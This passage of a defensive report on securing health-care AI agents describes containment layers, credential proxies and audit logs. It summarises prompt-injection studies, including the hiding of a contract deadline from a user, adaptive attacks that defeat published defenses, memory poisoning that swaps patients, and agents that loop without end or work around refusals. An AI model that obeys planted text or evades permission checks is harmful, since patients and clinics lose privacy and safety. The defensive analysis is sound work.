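Agents can also keep each other working without a useful purpose. After a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes. One also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. A limit on steps or total cost, like the budget in Muruaga's model, would have ended the exchange.

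Contact between agents sometimes helped. One agent warned another that a researcher's request looked like manipulation, and the second agent decided to stop complying. But agreement between agents was not always good evidence. When an email claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, two agents dismissed it and supported each other's conclusion. The email was fake, but both agents had checked by messaging the owner's supposedly stolen chat account.

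Separation of privilege works only if deceiving one party doesn't also deceive the other. If a clinic uses a second agent to approve referrals, that agent should get the recipient's address directly from the doctor's order, because the first agent's summary might repeat an address that an attacker planted.

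## Containing an agent that has been taken over

Checks on tool calls do little if an agent can bypass the tools. Many agents have a command shell on their own computer, which may also store passwords and keys and have an open internet connection. Planted text could lead such an agent to find a key in a file and use it to contact the record system without going through the tool that the clinic had restricted. Containment limits what the agent's computer can do, on the assumption that the model is already following an attacker's instructions.

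*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a health technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agents use OpenClaw, the open-source framework also used in *Agents of Chaos*. Each agent has its own virtual machine and can run commands, install software and edit the files that contain its instructions. Maiti's design puts four layers of protection around each agent.

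### An isolated runtime

The first layer is a container, which separates the agent from other programs on the same machine. Containers normally share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent escape. gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the machine's kernel. The second kernel receives every system call, which is a program's request to open a file, start another program or use the network. It blocks attempts to read another container's files or take control of the machine.

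gVisor slows the agent only slightly. Maiti reports that it adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and makes reading files 20% to 40% slower, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

The sandbox can't protect what the agent needs for its work. The referral agent would still have the patient's chart and a way to send letters from inside its container.

### Keys the agent never holds

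The second layer is a credential proxy, a separate program that runs beside the agent and holds its keys. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key. The proxy checks the request's destination and size, and how many requests the agent has sent recently, then adds the key and forwards the request. It returns only the response, so an attacker who controls the agent can't copy the key and keep using it after the company shuts the agent down.

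Until then, the attacker can send requests through the proxy. If the key gives access to every chart, the proxy will add the key to a request for any chart, which makes the proxy another confused deputy. So the clinic still needs a narrow key, or a proxy that also checks which patient each request concerns.

### A list of permitted destinations

The third layer checks each outgoing connection against a list of allowed destinations for that type of agent. In Maiti's design, development agents may contact Anthropic, the code-hosting site GitHub and the project tracker Linear. Operations agents may contact Anthropic and the messaging services Slack and Telegram. The network blocks and logs all other connections, so an instruction to send patient data to an attacker's own website fails even if the model obeys it. Someone has to maintain the list, partly because large services often change their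 network addresses.

Data can still leave through a permitted service, because a list that allows GitHub allows the attacker's account as well as the company's. The credential proxy always adds the company's key, which should keep data out of the attacker's account, but the agent may be able to bypass the proxy. The design runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, which applies network rules to a whole group of containers. The agent and its proxy appear to share a group, so the agent could contact GitHub directly with a key supplied in the planted text. Giving only the proxy a route to the internet would prevent this.

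### Labels on untrusted text

The fourth layer works inside the prompt. OpenClaw attaches an envelope containing the sender's identity, the channel and the time to each incoming message. It also labels display names, quoted messages and tool results as untrusted. The prompt includes five rules for the model, such as never treating quoted text as a command and asking the user when an instruction is unclear.

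The framework writes the envelope, so a stranger who copies the owner's display name does not change the identity it records. But this layer doesn't block anything itself. The model has to read the labels and act on them, which is why Maiti calls this the "most brittle" of the four layers. Maiti reports that labels made agents less likely to follow planted instructions but gives no figures. Similar markers barely helped in Shavit's tests.

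### What the audit found

On March 11, 2026, an automated audit of the nine machines found four high-severity problems:

- One agent had 12 keys in a settings file that its shell loads at startup, including keys for GitHub and for the Amazon service through which the fleet uses Claude.
- The same agent's main configuration file, which held its stored credentials, was readable by every user and program on the machine.
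- A second agent's configuration file had the same problem.
- A third agent had a key for the Amazon service in its shell settings.

The auditing software fixed all four the same day. Six of the nine machines had no finding above low severity. Maiti still lists the medium-severity findings as open. They concern credentials in files scattered around two agents' workspaces.

The repair may also have been incomplete. The software removed the keys from the settings files, but Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys, and a company should assume that someone has copied any key exposed this way. The software also saved backups of the old files, which may still contain the keys.

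### A design that was still being built

Maiti's abstract describes the architecture as "developed and deployed", but the body of the paper calls the full version the "current migration target". The table compares it with the newest machine image, which is the standard setup the company installs on its agents' machines.

| | Machine image of March 9, 2026 | Full design |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate user accounts | gVisor |
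| Keys | Files that only their owner should be able to read | Credential proxy |
| Outgoing connections | Logging and a filter on website names | List of permitted destinations for each agent |
| Untrusted text | Written rules | Written rules, envelopes and labels |

The image therefore had only part of one of the four layers, the one Maiti considers weakest. The audit is good evidence of what goes wrong without a credential proxy, but it doesn't show that the proxy works.

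The claims about attacks are weaker still. Maiti claims in the abstract to cover all eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, but in the text claims direct protection for nine. Maiti's table lists a full defense for eight and a partial one for a ninth. Of the other two, one is a matter for the model's provider and the other is helpful behavior that needs no defense. Maiti reports no test in which anyone attacked the finished design. The labelling layer is the only defense for two of the eight, the copied display name and the "constitution" that an outsider could edit.

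The dates don't fit well either. Maiti reports 90 days of progressive hardening, but the first machine image dates from February 3 and the paper from March, which leaves 56 days at most, though the fleet may have been running before that image existed. Maiti is also an executive at the health technology company Commure and runs a security company. This is therefore an insider's account, but it is still useful because few companies publish a list of the keys they left exposed.

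### Similar controls under attack

Researchers have tested similar controls against attacks on supercomputers, where many users share storage and machines. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions. Such an agent can leak data through the encrypted connection to its own language model. No destination list can block that connection without disabling the agent.

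Three of four test attacks planted instructions in a shared data file, a shared temporary folder and the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent left data for another to collect and send. A strict sandbox, a network monitor and a file audit each detected two of the four attacks. Software that monitored each agent separately for unusual behavior detected none, because each agent's actions looked plausible on their own.

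AEGIS, a research system, gives each job a profile of permitted files, destinations, tools and amounts of data. It records the agent's system calls, compares them with the profile every second and can slow down, suspend or end the job. AEGIS detected all four attacks in each of three trials, typically about half a second after they began. It raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions.

Some data still leaked within half a second. The median ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, and a patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis would fit easily in that. Li and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defense. They acknowledge that AEGIS can't detect misuse that the profile permits. A profile for the referral agent would at least be short, because the job involves one patient and one letter.

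### The agent that audits the others

Tony, the software that audited Maiti's fleet, is itself an OpenClaw agent. It can log in to all nine machines and change some of the company's audit settings, so it has more access than any agent it checks. It also reads the other agents' workspace files and command histories, so an attacker who has taken over one agent could leave instructions in a file that Tony will read. A successful attack on Tony would reach the whole fleet.

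The company limits Tony's cloud account to managing the fleet and logs its actions where it can't edit or delete them. The log helps an investigator but doesn't stop Tony from doing damage. It is Google's record of administrative changes to cloud resources, so it also may not include commands Tony runs after logging in to another agent's machine.

Maiti accepts that these limits don't remove the basic problem, and suggests either replacing the agent with an ordinary scanner or separating the finding of problems from the fixing of them. The scanner seems the better choice for most of this work. Checking who can read a file, or searching settings for text that looks like a key, doesn't require a language model, and an ordinary scanner won't follow instructions it finds in a file. It could have read-only access and send its findings to a person or a second program with permission to make a few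 specified repairs.

### What a log should record about an agent

A hospital's audit log normally records who used the system, when, from where and what they did, as *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains. A common standard for such logs, described in *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges*, is meant to answer questions such as which patients' records a user opened and which users opened a patient's record. For an agent, those answers leave out who asked for the work and why. An entry for the referral agent could look like this, with invented values:

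```
time       2026-12-04 10:42:07
agent      referral-agent, version 12
acting for dr-lee
patient    347
purpose    treatment: kidney referral
task       order 88213
request    read_lab_results
decision   allowed under policy 7
```

The agent shouldn't fill in any of these fields, because planted text could influence what it writes. The record server can take the agent's and doctor's identities from the signed token, and the patient, purpose and task from the doctor's order. The server should also log refusals, because a referral agent that asks for patient 348 has either made a mistake or been manipulated by an attacker.

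The task number makes the log much easier to check. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, cites a 2011 study in which Fabbri and LeFevre automatically found explanations for more than 94% of record accesses. With that number in every entry, ordinary code could look for agent requests that match no order, or that continue after the letter has been sent. The clinic should also keep the exact letter the agent sent. Otherwise an investigator could see that the agent read the right laboratory results but not whether it reported them correctly.

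### What logs catch, and when

Recent cases of staff snooping show that logs are good for reconstructing misuse once someone suspects it. HRD's *Hospital employee fired after accessing 98 patient records without authorization* describes a hospital clerk in Saskatchewan, Canada, who opened records improperly 102 times in almost a year. The hospital found out because the clerk asked a colleague about a pregnancy that the colleague had kept private. An audit after that revealed the rest. In Newfoundland and Labrador, a patient complained first and the log then confirmed one improper access, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Report PH-2026-001 Released* (2026).

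An early warning can make a log far more useful. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Preventing health privacy breaches* describes how an alert about suspicious activity on one chart led a hospital to run a targeted audit, which found that the physician had opened more than 3,900 charts. The physician had opened them remotely, outside working hours, and for patients not under the physician's care, all of which a simple rule could check.

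Deciding whether an access was improper can take much longer than finding it. In Nottingham, England, hospital staff looked at the records of three people killed in a 2023 attack. The hospital trust began investigating in early 2025 and had completed its first investigations by May 2026 (West Bridgford Wire, *NUH sacks 11 staff after Nottingham attacks victims’ records accessed inappropriately*). The trust dismissed 11 people and took action against 14 others. NHS England issued guidance on unlawful access that July, then revised it in August with examples of lawful and unlawful access. The British Medical Association had asked for clarification (Pye, 2026, *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records*).

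Software can look for suspicious access without waiting for a complaint, but the evidence that this works is weak. Hoang simulated access logs from eight health care providers. On the larger and noisier set, simple rules caught about half of the improper sessions. A machine-learning method produced 79% fewer alerts but missed about 91% of the improper sessions. Results for the smaller set are unusable because the rules caught everything according to the abstract and nothing according to the results section.

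In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) report a much better score for a neural network, 0.93 out of 1. They also used synthetic logs and note that tests on real logs are rare.

Such tests can understate how many false alarms a hospital would get. About 20% of Hoang's sessions were improper, which is probably far above the rate in a real hospital. Suppose staff open 100,000 charts a day and ten of those accesses are improper. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, or more than 100 for each improper access it catches.

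Agents could make detection harder if they share accounts with people. *From Simulation to Healthcare* (2026) describes software that learns normal staff activity and flags a burst of requests as a possible attack. An agent preparing a legitimate referral through a doctor's account might trigger the same alarm. If the hospital sets the software to ignore such bursts, the software could also miss an attacker using that account. If each agent has a separate identity, the hospital can compare the referral agent's activity with a short list of actions expected of that agent.

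The response also has to be much faster than it usually is for people. The Saskatchewan hospital cut off the clerk's access eight weeks after the colleague's report. Hoang's checklist for hospitals allows two business days between an alert and its first review, which is far too long for an agent that can open thousands of charts in a few hours. A clinic can suspend an agent automatically when a request matches no order. If the alarm is false, the doctor can write that letter by hand.

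## Planted instructions and attackers who keep trying

Containment starts from the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent. How often attackers gain control depends on the model, the quality of the attack and the number of tries. One way to take over the referral agent is to plant an instruction in a letter from another hospital, and researchers have measured many times how often models follow such instructions.

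### A competition to fool 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to fool 13 leading models. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes.

In each attempt, the competitor wrote text for one email, file or web page that an agent would read during a harmless job. To win, the competitor usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The competitor plants text instructing the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user doesn't learn of the deadline.

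Competitors succeeded 8,648 times, with at least one success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, as the referral agent does, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

These rates don't predict how often a real attack would work. The competitors could read the whole conversation and knew which action they needed to cause, whereas an outsider writing to a clinic would have to guess. On the other hand, the rates include beginners' failed attempts, which lower them. The results are less reassuring when counted by scenario, since competitors beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the competitors were not running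 out of ideas.

Attacks that work on one model often work on others. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who has fooled one hospital's agent therefore has an attack that may also work on another hospital's, even if that agent uses a different model.

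### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Some models have improved. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark.

Improvement is uneven, though. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of several model families, found that planted instructions compromised an average of 19.6% of runs. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, so a clinic can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

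How well a model resists planted instructions can also depend on its task. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards on.

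*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by revising planted text after each failure. On 1,024 web tasks, the original text fooled seven models in 0.49% to 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, the attacker fooled Claude Sonnet 5 in 30.7% of tasks, GPT-5.5 in 65.2%, and the other five models in 79% to 95%.

Attackers succeeded much more often at changing an answer than at making the agent change something in an application. Against Sonnet 5, they succeeded in 40.6% of tasks when they wanted a false answer and 7.9% when they wanted an action. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. If the same holds for the referral agent, a planted sentence is more likely to distort what the letter says than to delete a note or change the recipient. Permissions do less to prevent a distorted letter than to prevent those other results.

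### Published defenses against an adaptive attacker

Many developers add a defense around the model and report that it stops nearly every attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack software that wasn't adapted to the defense.

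The new attackers adapted. Their software proposed several versions of an attack, scored how close each came to working, kept the best and wrote new versions from those, over and over. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defenses fell to more than 90% of the automated attacks:

- Two defenses change the prompt, either by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
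- MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Attack success rose from 2% to 96%.
- Four filters scan text for signs of an attack. Three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.
- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

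On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers. But all 12 defenses depend on a model resisting an attack or recognizing one, and an attacker can search for wording that gets past a model. Wording has no effect on checks in ordinary code, such as Progent's, which held up better than a text filter in Ma and colleagues' adaptive tests.

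### Why one study found success rates near 90%

In March 2026, a test with real tools produced figures that look impossible to reconcile with the competition's. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten working MCP servers with 122 tools for jobs such as managing cloud computers, databases and email. A language model wrote 100 harmless requests and 50 malicious ones. The researchers planted five randomly chosen malicious requests in each harmless task, which made 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two designs.

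Agents that chose each step as they went followed the planted request 90.55% of the time on average, compared with 79.05% for agents that wrote a plan and then carried it out. A plan seems to help an agent notice that a request doesn't belong, although DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse with a plan.

GPT-5 took part in both studies. It followed 90.2% of the planted requests here when it worked without a plan, but no model in the competition exceeded 8.5%. The difference must therefore come largely from the tests:

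| | Gray Swan competition | Test with real tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the attacks | 464 people of very mixed skill | A language model, which gave each request a plausible reason |
| What the rate counts | Every attempt, including early experiments | Finished attacks, each tried as written |
| What the attack had to do | Usually cause one exact action and hide it | Misuse a privilege |
| Scenarios | Harmful actions designed to resemble the task | Random pairs of a task and an attack |

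The second study also used no added defenses, and it doesn't define exactly what counted as a success. A looser definition would raise the rate. The competition switched off extended reasoning in most models, which could have affected its results in either direction.

The competition measures how hard it is for people to write a working attack, and the March study shows what can happen once someone has a good one and the agent holds powerful tools. Neither figure is the probability that a clinic's agent will be fooled in a given week. Many of the March attacks would fail against an agent that had only the tools its task required.

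### A health workflow before and after a redesign

Few attack studies use clinical software. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested an application that writes medical reports, including ones on whether a patient has Covid-19. All the patients were synthetic. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the application assembled the agent's prompt from data held on the user's side, which the user could alter.

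The redesign divided the work among several agents. Code restricted each agent to a short list of tools, and each received only the data it needed. The application assembled prompts on its own server, and a filter screened the incoming request for planted instructions.

Kearns wrote 20 attack scenarios for each of three routes and ran them on five small, inexpensive models:

- A user alters the data on its way to the server. This worked 59% of the time in the original design. The redesign doesn't build prompts from that data, so the route no longer exists.
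- Someone writes an instruction into a free-text field of the record. Success fell from 42% to 25%.
- Someone hides an instruction in the notes attached to reference X-rays that the agent looks up. Success fell from 31% to 10%.

The averages conceal a sharp division by what the attacker wanted. These figures combine the second and third routes:

| Attacker's goal | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
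| Make the agent misuse a tool | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40% | 0% |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis, through X-ray notes | 48% | 20% |
| Change the diagnosis, through a text field | 76.7% | 73.3% |

No attack on the redesigned version disclosed a patient's record, compared with seven on the original. The three remaining disclosures revealed system details, such as the list of tools. The redesign also stopped seven tool attacks that had worked before. In six of them, the model still attempted the forbidden call, and the code enforcing the tool lists blocked it.

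Of the 35 attacks that beat the redesign, 32 changed the diagnosis, which required no forbidden tool or extra data. Two scenarios imitated a physician's note that dictated a particular probability of Covid-19, and both worked on every model in both designs. Like the attacks that passed Alhindi's kernel, these used only functions the task needed.

A stricter limit on who can write in the record would stop an outsider from planting such a note, but not a member of staff or someone with a stolen login. Kearns proposes an untested safeguard in which ordinary code copies the result from the X-ray software straight into the report, so that the language model cannot change it, and then checks the model's summary against that result.

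The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, though each took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. It isn't clear which change is responsible for the improved security. Of the 43 attacks that worked before the redesign and failed after it, the tool lists stopped six and the filter at most six more. Kearns also ran each scenario once, scored every result alone, sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the results, and did not try attacks that adapt to the finished design.

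### Harmful advice from altered text

A model can harm a patient without calling any tool. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of the conversations, software secretly added instructions to the patient's message before the model received it. Some of the instructions cited invented research in favor of a dangerous drug.

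The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94.4%) and in four of the 108 normal ones. In 69.4% of the altered conversations, the unsafe advice was still there two turns later. The researchers then tried to get three larger models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. Five runs per model are too few for a precise rate, but they show that the vulnerability is not limited to cheap models.

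The attacker in this study controls something between the patient and the model, such as a malicious browser extension. A narrow token for the record system would not stop this attack, which never touches the records. Denying the chatbot permission to prescribe would help with thalidomide, since a doctor or pharmacist would still have to agree, but not with red ginseng, another substance in the study, which the patient can buy without a prescription. A clinic can control the extensions on its own computers, but not those on a patient's phone.

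*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a much larger benchmark of medical questions, with 9,697 cases. Of these, 1,226 are attacks, and the rest are harmless or borderline questions that help measure side effects. In 644 of the attacks, the instruction is in the user's own question, and in the other 582 it is in a document the model has looked up, such as a false update to a treatment guideline.

The researchers tested 13 openly available models, most of them fairly old, and graded the harm in each answer. Without a defense, instructions in the question led to serious harm in 64% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model, while instructions in a document did so in 1.6% to 64%. Instructions in documents more often led to moderate harm, such as a misleading account of the evidence.

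These rates are less reliable than the size of the benchmark suggests. They come from a test portion with 131 attacks per model. Another language model did the grading, and about 27% of its verdicts were unusable. The researchers counted each of those as the worst outcome, a cautious choice that may make the models look more dangerous than they are.

Every document attack in this benchmark starts with the false guideline already in the model's input. The control that matters is applied earlier, by limiting who can add documents to the library and which sources the agent may search. These limits would keep out a stranger's false guideline, but not one from an approved editor. They also would not stop an instruction in the user's own question. In that case, permissions can only limit what a misled model can do next.

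Planted text doesn't have to be legible to people, either. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four models from 2024, using instructions placed in or alongside images of cancers, some in tiny or very faint lettering. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers in normal tests and 89% when the input included an instruction to ignore them. An agent whose token lets it open a scan can also read whatever is written on it, so the clinic would again need an independent check of the result.

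### A false memory about a patient

The attacks described so far affect the task in which the agent reads the planted text. An agent that keeps a memory can carry the damage into someone else's task. Some agents save each request with the steps they took, then look up similar old requests to use as examples. If all users share that memory, one user's false entry can mislead the agent when it works for another user.

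In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, using a public research database of real, de-identified patient data. The attacker was an ordinary user who could only ask questions. Some questions contained a brief false statement linking one patient's number to another's. The agent answered them and saved the results.

The memory already held 5,842 genuine entries, and the attacker added at most 90 for each pair of patients. When another user later asked about the first patient, the agent looked up the second patient in 75.2% of cases. A clinician who asked for a patient's prescriptions could get another patient's, with no sign of anything wrong. In a second database, the attacker made the agent substitute one drug for another in 92.6% of cases.

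A language model that screened each question before the agent saved it caught none of the false patient links. Another defense, which compared the entries the agent retrieved, caught 75.6% of the false ones but also flagged 44.9% of the genuine ones, far too many for daily use.

Chen and colleagues did not test access control, but its effects are fairly easy to work out:

| Control | Wrong patient | Wrong drug |
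|---|---|---|
| Doctor's full login | Doesn't stop it, because the doctor may open both charts | Doesn't stop it |
| Token for one patient | Stops it, because the server refuses the second patient's chart | Doesn't stop it, because the chart is the right one |
| Separate memory for each user | Stops it, unless the attacker has the clinician's login | Stops it, with the same exception |

If the agent's token covers only one patient, a corrupted memory that points it to another patient's chart causes a visible refusal instead of a dangerous silent error. The clinician gets no answer until somebody cleans the memory, but nobody treats a patient from another person's chart. The simplest solution for the referral agent is to keep no memory between referrals.

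### What repeated attempts add up to

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one attempt's result has no influence on the next, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 0.5% success rate, a single attempt almost always fails, but after 139 attempts an attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded at least once. The probability is 63% after 200 attempts and 99% after 1,000. At 8.5%, the highest rate in the competition, 26 attempts give an attacker a 90% chance of succeeding.

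Real attempts are not independent, and several of the tests show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 strong attempts on that model. The table compares them with results for Opus 4.6, tested without safeguards on a graphical interface, and for two of the models in the web test.

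| Model | Success on first attempt | Attempts | Success if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | up to 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | up to 64 | 27% | 65.2% |

In the first four rows, the attacker did worse than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. For example, if attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 20 and never succeed in the rest, the success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100.

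GPT-5.5 is the opposite case. Attacks rarely succeeded on the first attempt because nobody had adapted the text to the model, but the attacker improved with practice. A very low success rate for fixed attacks can therefore be very misleading. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses a better measure, the share of scenarios in which the first k adaptive attempts all fail, and gives teams of attacking agents up to 320 attempts.

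An attacker can practice on a private copy of the same kind of agent and send the clinic only the version that worked, rather than 200 strange letters that the clinic might notice. In the competition, successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same model. The success rate for an attacker who has practiced may therefore be closer to 50% than to 0.5%. Limiting the number of documents from one sender is still worthwhile, because it stops the attacker from practicing on the clinic itself.

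### One patient, a ward or a whole hospital

Suppose the attacker makes up to 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, stops after the first success, and takes every record the agent's token can open.

| What the token can open | Chance of a success | Records lost in a success | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | 63% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A ward of 30 patients | 63% | 30 | 19 |
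| A hospital's 500,000 records | 63% | 500,000 | about 317,000 |

The second column is the same in every row because the model reads the same planted text regardless of what its token permits. Narrowing the token from the whole hospital to one patient leaves the attacker's chance of success at 63% but cuts the average loss by a factor of 500,000.

When each token opens only one patient's record, an attacker can keep trying after the first success, but each further success exposes only one more record. At about five successes per thousand attempts, collecting 500,000 records would take around 100 million attempts. The attacker may also gain little from a success, since a patient who plants text in their own referral letter would get an agent that can open only their own chart.

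The bottom row is a worst case because it assumes the agent has time to take all half a million records. At one request per second, that would take almost six days. A token that expires after ten minutes would end the theft at 600 records, provided the agent could not renew it. A cap on the number of charts per task would end it sooner. If the network also blocks unknown destinations, the attacker may get nothing out.

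The number of records an agent can open helps measure the risk of theft, but not the risk of falsified information. An attacker who wants to put a false result in the referral letter needs the agent to open only that patient's chart, which it must do anyway. A token limited to one patient can therefore only keep the error from spreading to other patients.

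## Valid users, stolen accounts and agents that work around a refusal

A permission check can work as designed and still let the wrong person see health data. A curious employee can ask the clinic's agent about a neighbor, and a thief with a doctor's token may not need the model at all. Neither has to fool the model, as an attacker who plants instructions does. A different problem arises when the check denies a request and the agent, with nobody attacking it, tries to get access another way.

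### Snooping with an agent's help

The Ontario physician who searched a shared record system for newborn boys had to run the searches and collect the parents' details by hand. An agent with the physician's full login could do the same job from a one-sentence instruction. It could also read every free-text note and find, for example, a colleague's depression that is mentioned in a note but missing from the problem list.

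The access log may not show the full extent of this access, because one FHIR search can return hundreds of patients' records and a server that logs only requests would record a single line. To make the log useful, the server has to record each patient whose data it returned.

A limit on volume should also count patients per user across all sessions, since otherwise the user could get around it by starting a new session. Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day and the clinic lets the doctor's agent open 40 different charts a day. A snooping doctor could look up 15 extra patients a day, and would need 260 working days to open the 3,900 charts that an unlimited agent could open in about an hour. That leaves plenty of time for an audit or a complaint. The limit would not stop the doctor from opening a single chart, such as a neighbor's.

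A purpose check can help the neighbor if it doesn't rely on the user's stated reason, since anyone can type "treatment" into a box. The server should look for something the hospital recorded for another reason, such as an appointment, an admission or an order. Thornton and colleagues' gate did something similar when it blocked users who had the right role but no recorded relationship with the patient.

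Such checks will refuse some legitimate requests. Fabbri and LeFevre's software found an explanation for more than 94% of record accesses, which could still leave nearly 6,000 unexplained each day in a hospital with 100,000 daily accesses. Refusing all of those would be dangerous if doctors made the requests, but much less so if an agent did, because the doctor could still open the chart by hand. A hospital can therefore apply a stricter rule to the agent than to the doctor it works for.

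A doctor could get past the check by ordering a false referral for the neighbor. But this is much riskier for the doctor than a quick look, because it leaves a false order in the neighbor's record under the doctor's name, where the neighbor or a colleague may notice it.

Tying the agent's token to the open chart removes most of the speed that an agent adds to snooping. To snoop on a hundred patients, a user must open a hundred charts under the user's own name. The agent still speeds up searches within one chart. It could take only a few minutes to search thirty years of notes for any mention of a pregnancy or drug use.

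| What the user does | Limit on patients per day | Check for an order or appointment | Token for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the whole hospital for a kind of patient | Slows it | Stops most of it | Stops it |
| Looks up one neighbor | No effect | Stops it, unless the user creates a false order | No effect if the user can open the chart |
| Searches a current patient's old notes out of curiosity | No effect | No effect | No effect |

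For the bottom row, the clinic would have to limit the agent to the records needed for the job, such as the latest note. The doctor could still read the old notes without the agent.

### A login without a second check

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of American medicine, began with a stolen login. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that criminals used the login on February 12 to enter a remote-access portal. The portal did not require a second factor, such as a code from the user's phone. The criminals moved to other systems, copied data and, nine days after entering, started the ransomware that locked the company's computers. According to HHS, the attack affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population.

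No AI agent was involved in this case, but it is relevant because an agent's access also begins with somebody signing in, and software that can open a chart every second could open hundreds of thousands in nine days.

A second factor would have made the stolen password much less useful, but it protects an agent less well. The doctor enters a code when signing in, and the authorization server then issues a token. A thief who copies that token can use it without entering a code. An agent that runs overnight also has no one to enter a code, so it usually relies on a key stored on its machine.

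### Why a valid token needs no jailbreak

Someone who holds the referral agent's token can bypass the model and send requests to the record server with a short script. The system prompt, the model's training to refuse harmful requests and any limits in the agent's host program then have no effect. The server's checks on the token all pass because the token is genuine.

A thief with the doctor's password may prefer to work through the agent, since it can already operate the record system. The thief doesn't need to trick it, because "Summarize my diabetic patients who are due for a review" is an ordinary request from a doctor. Nothing in the text would cause a safer model to refuse.

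The limits that the server enforces and the token's expiry still restrict what someone can do with a stolen token. A clinic can also make a copied token harder to use with OAuth extensions that bind it to a private key held by the client program. The client must prove with each connection or request that it has the key. A thief with only the token can't supply that proof, but an attacker who controls the agent's machine can use the client program to supply it.

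A stolen token can keep working until it expires, even after a clinic cancels it. Many servers check a token's signature and expiry date themselves, without checking with the authorization server whether the token has been canceled. This is a good reason to issue tokens that last only minutes and to withhold the `offline_access` scope, which would let the thief obtain new ones.

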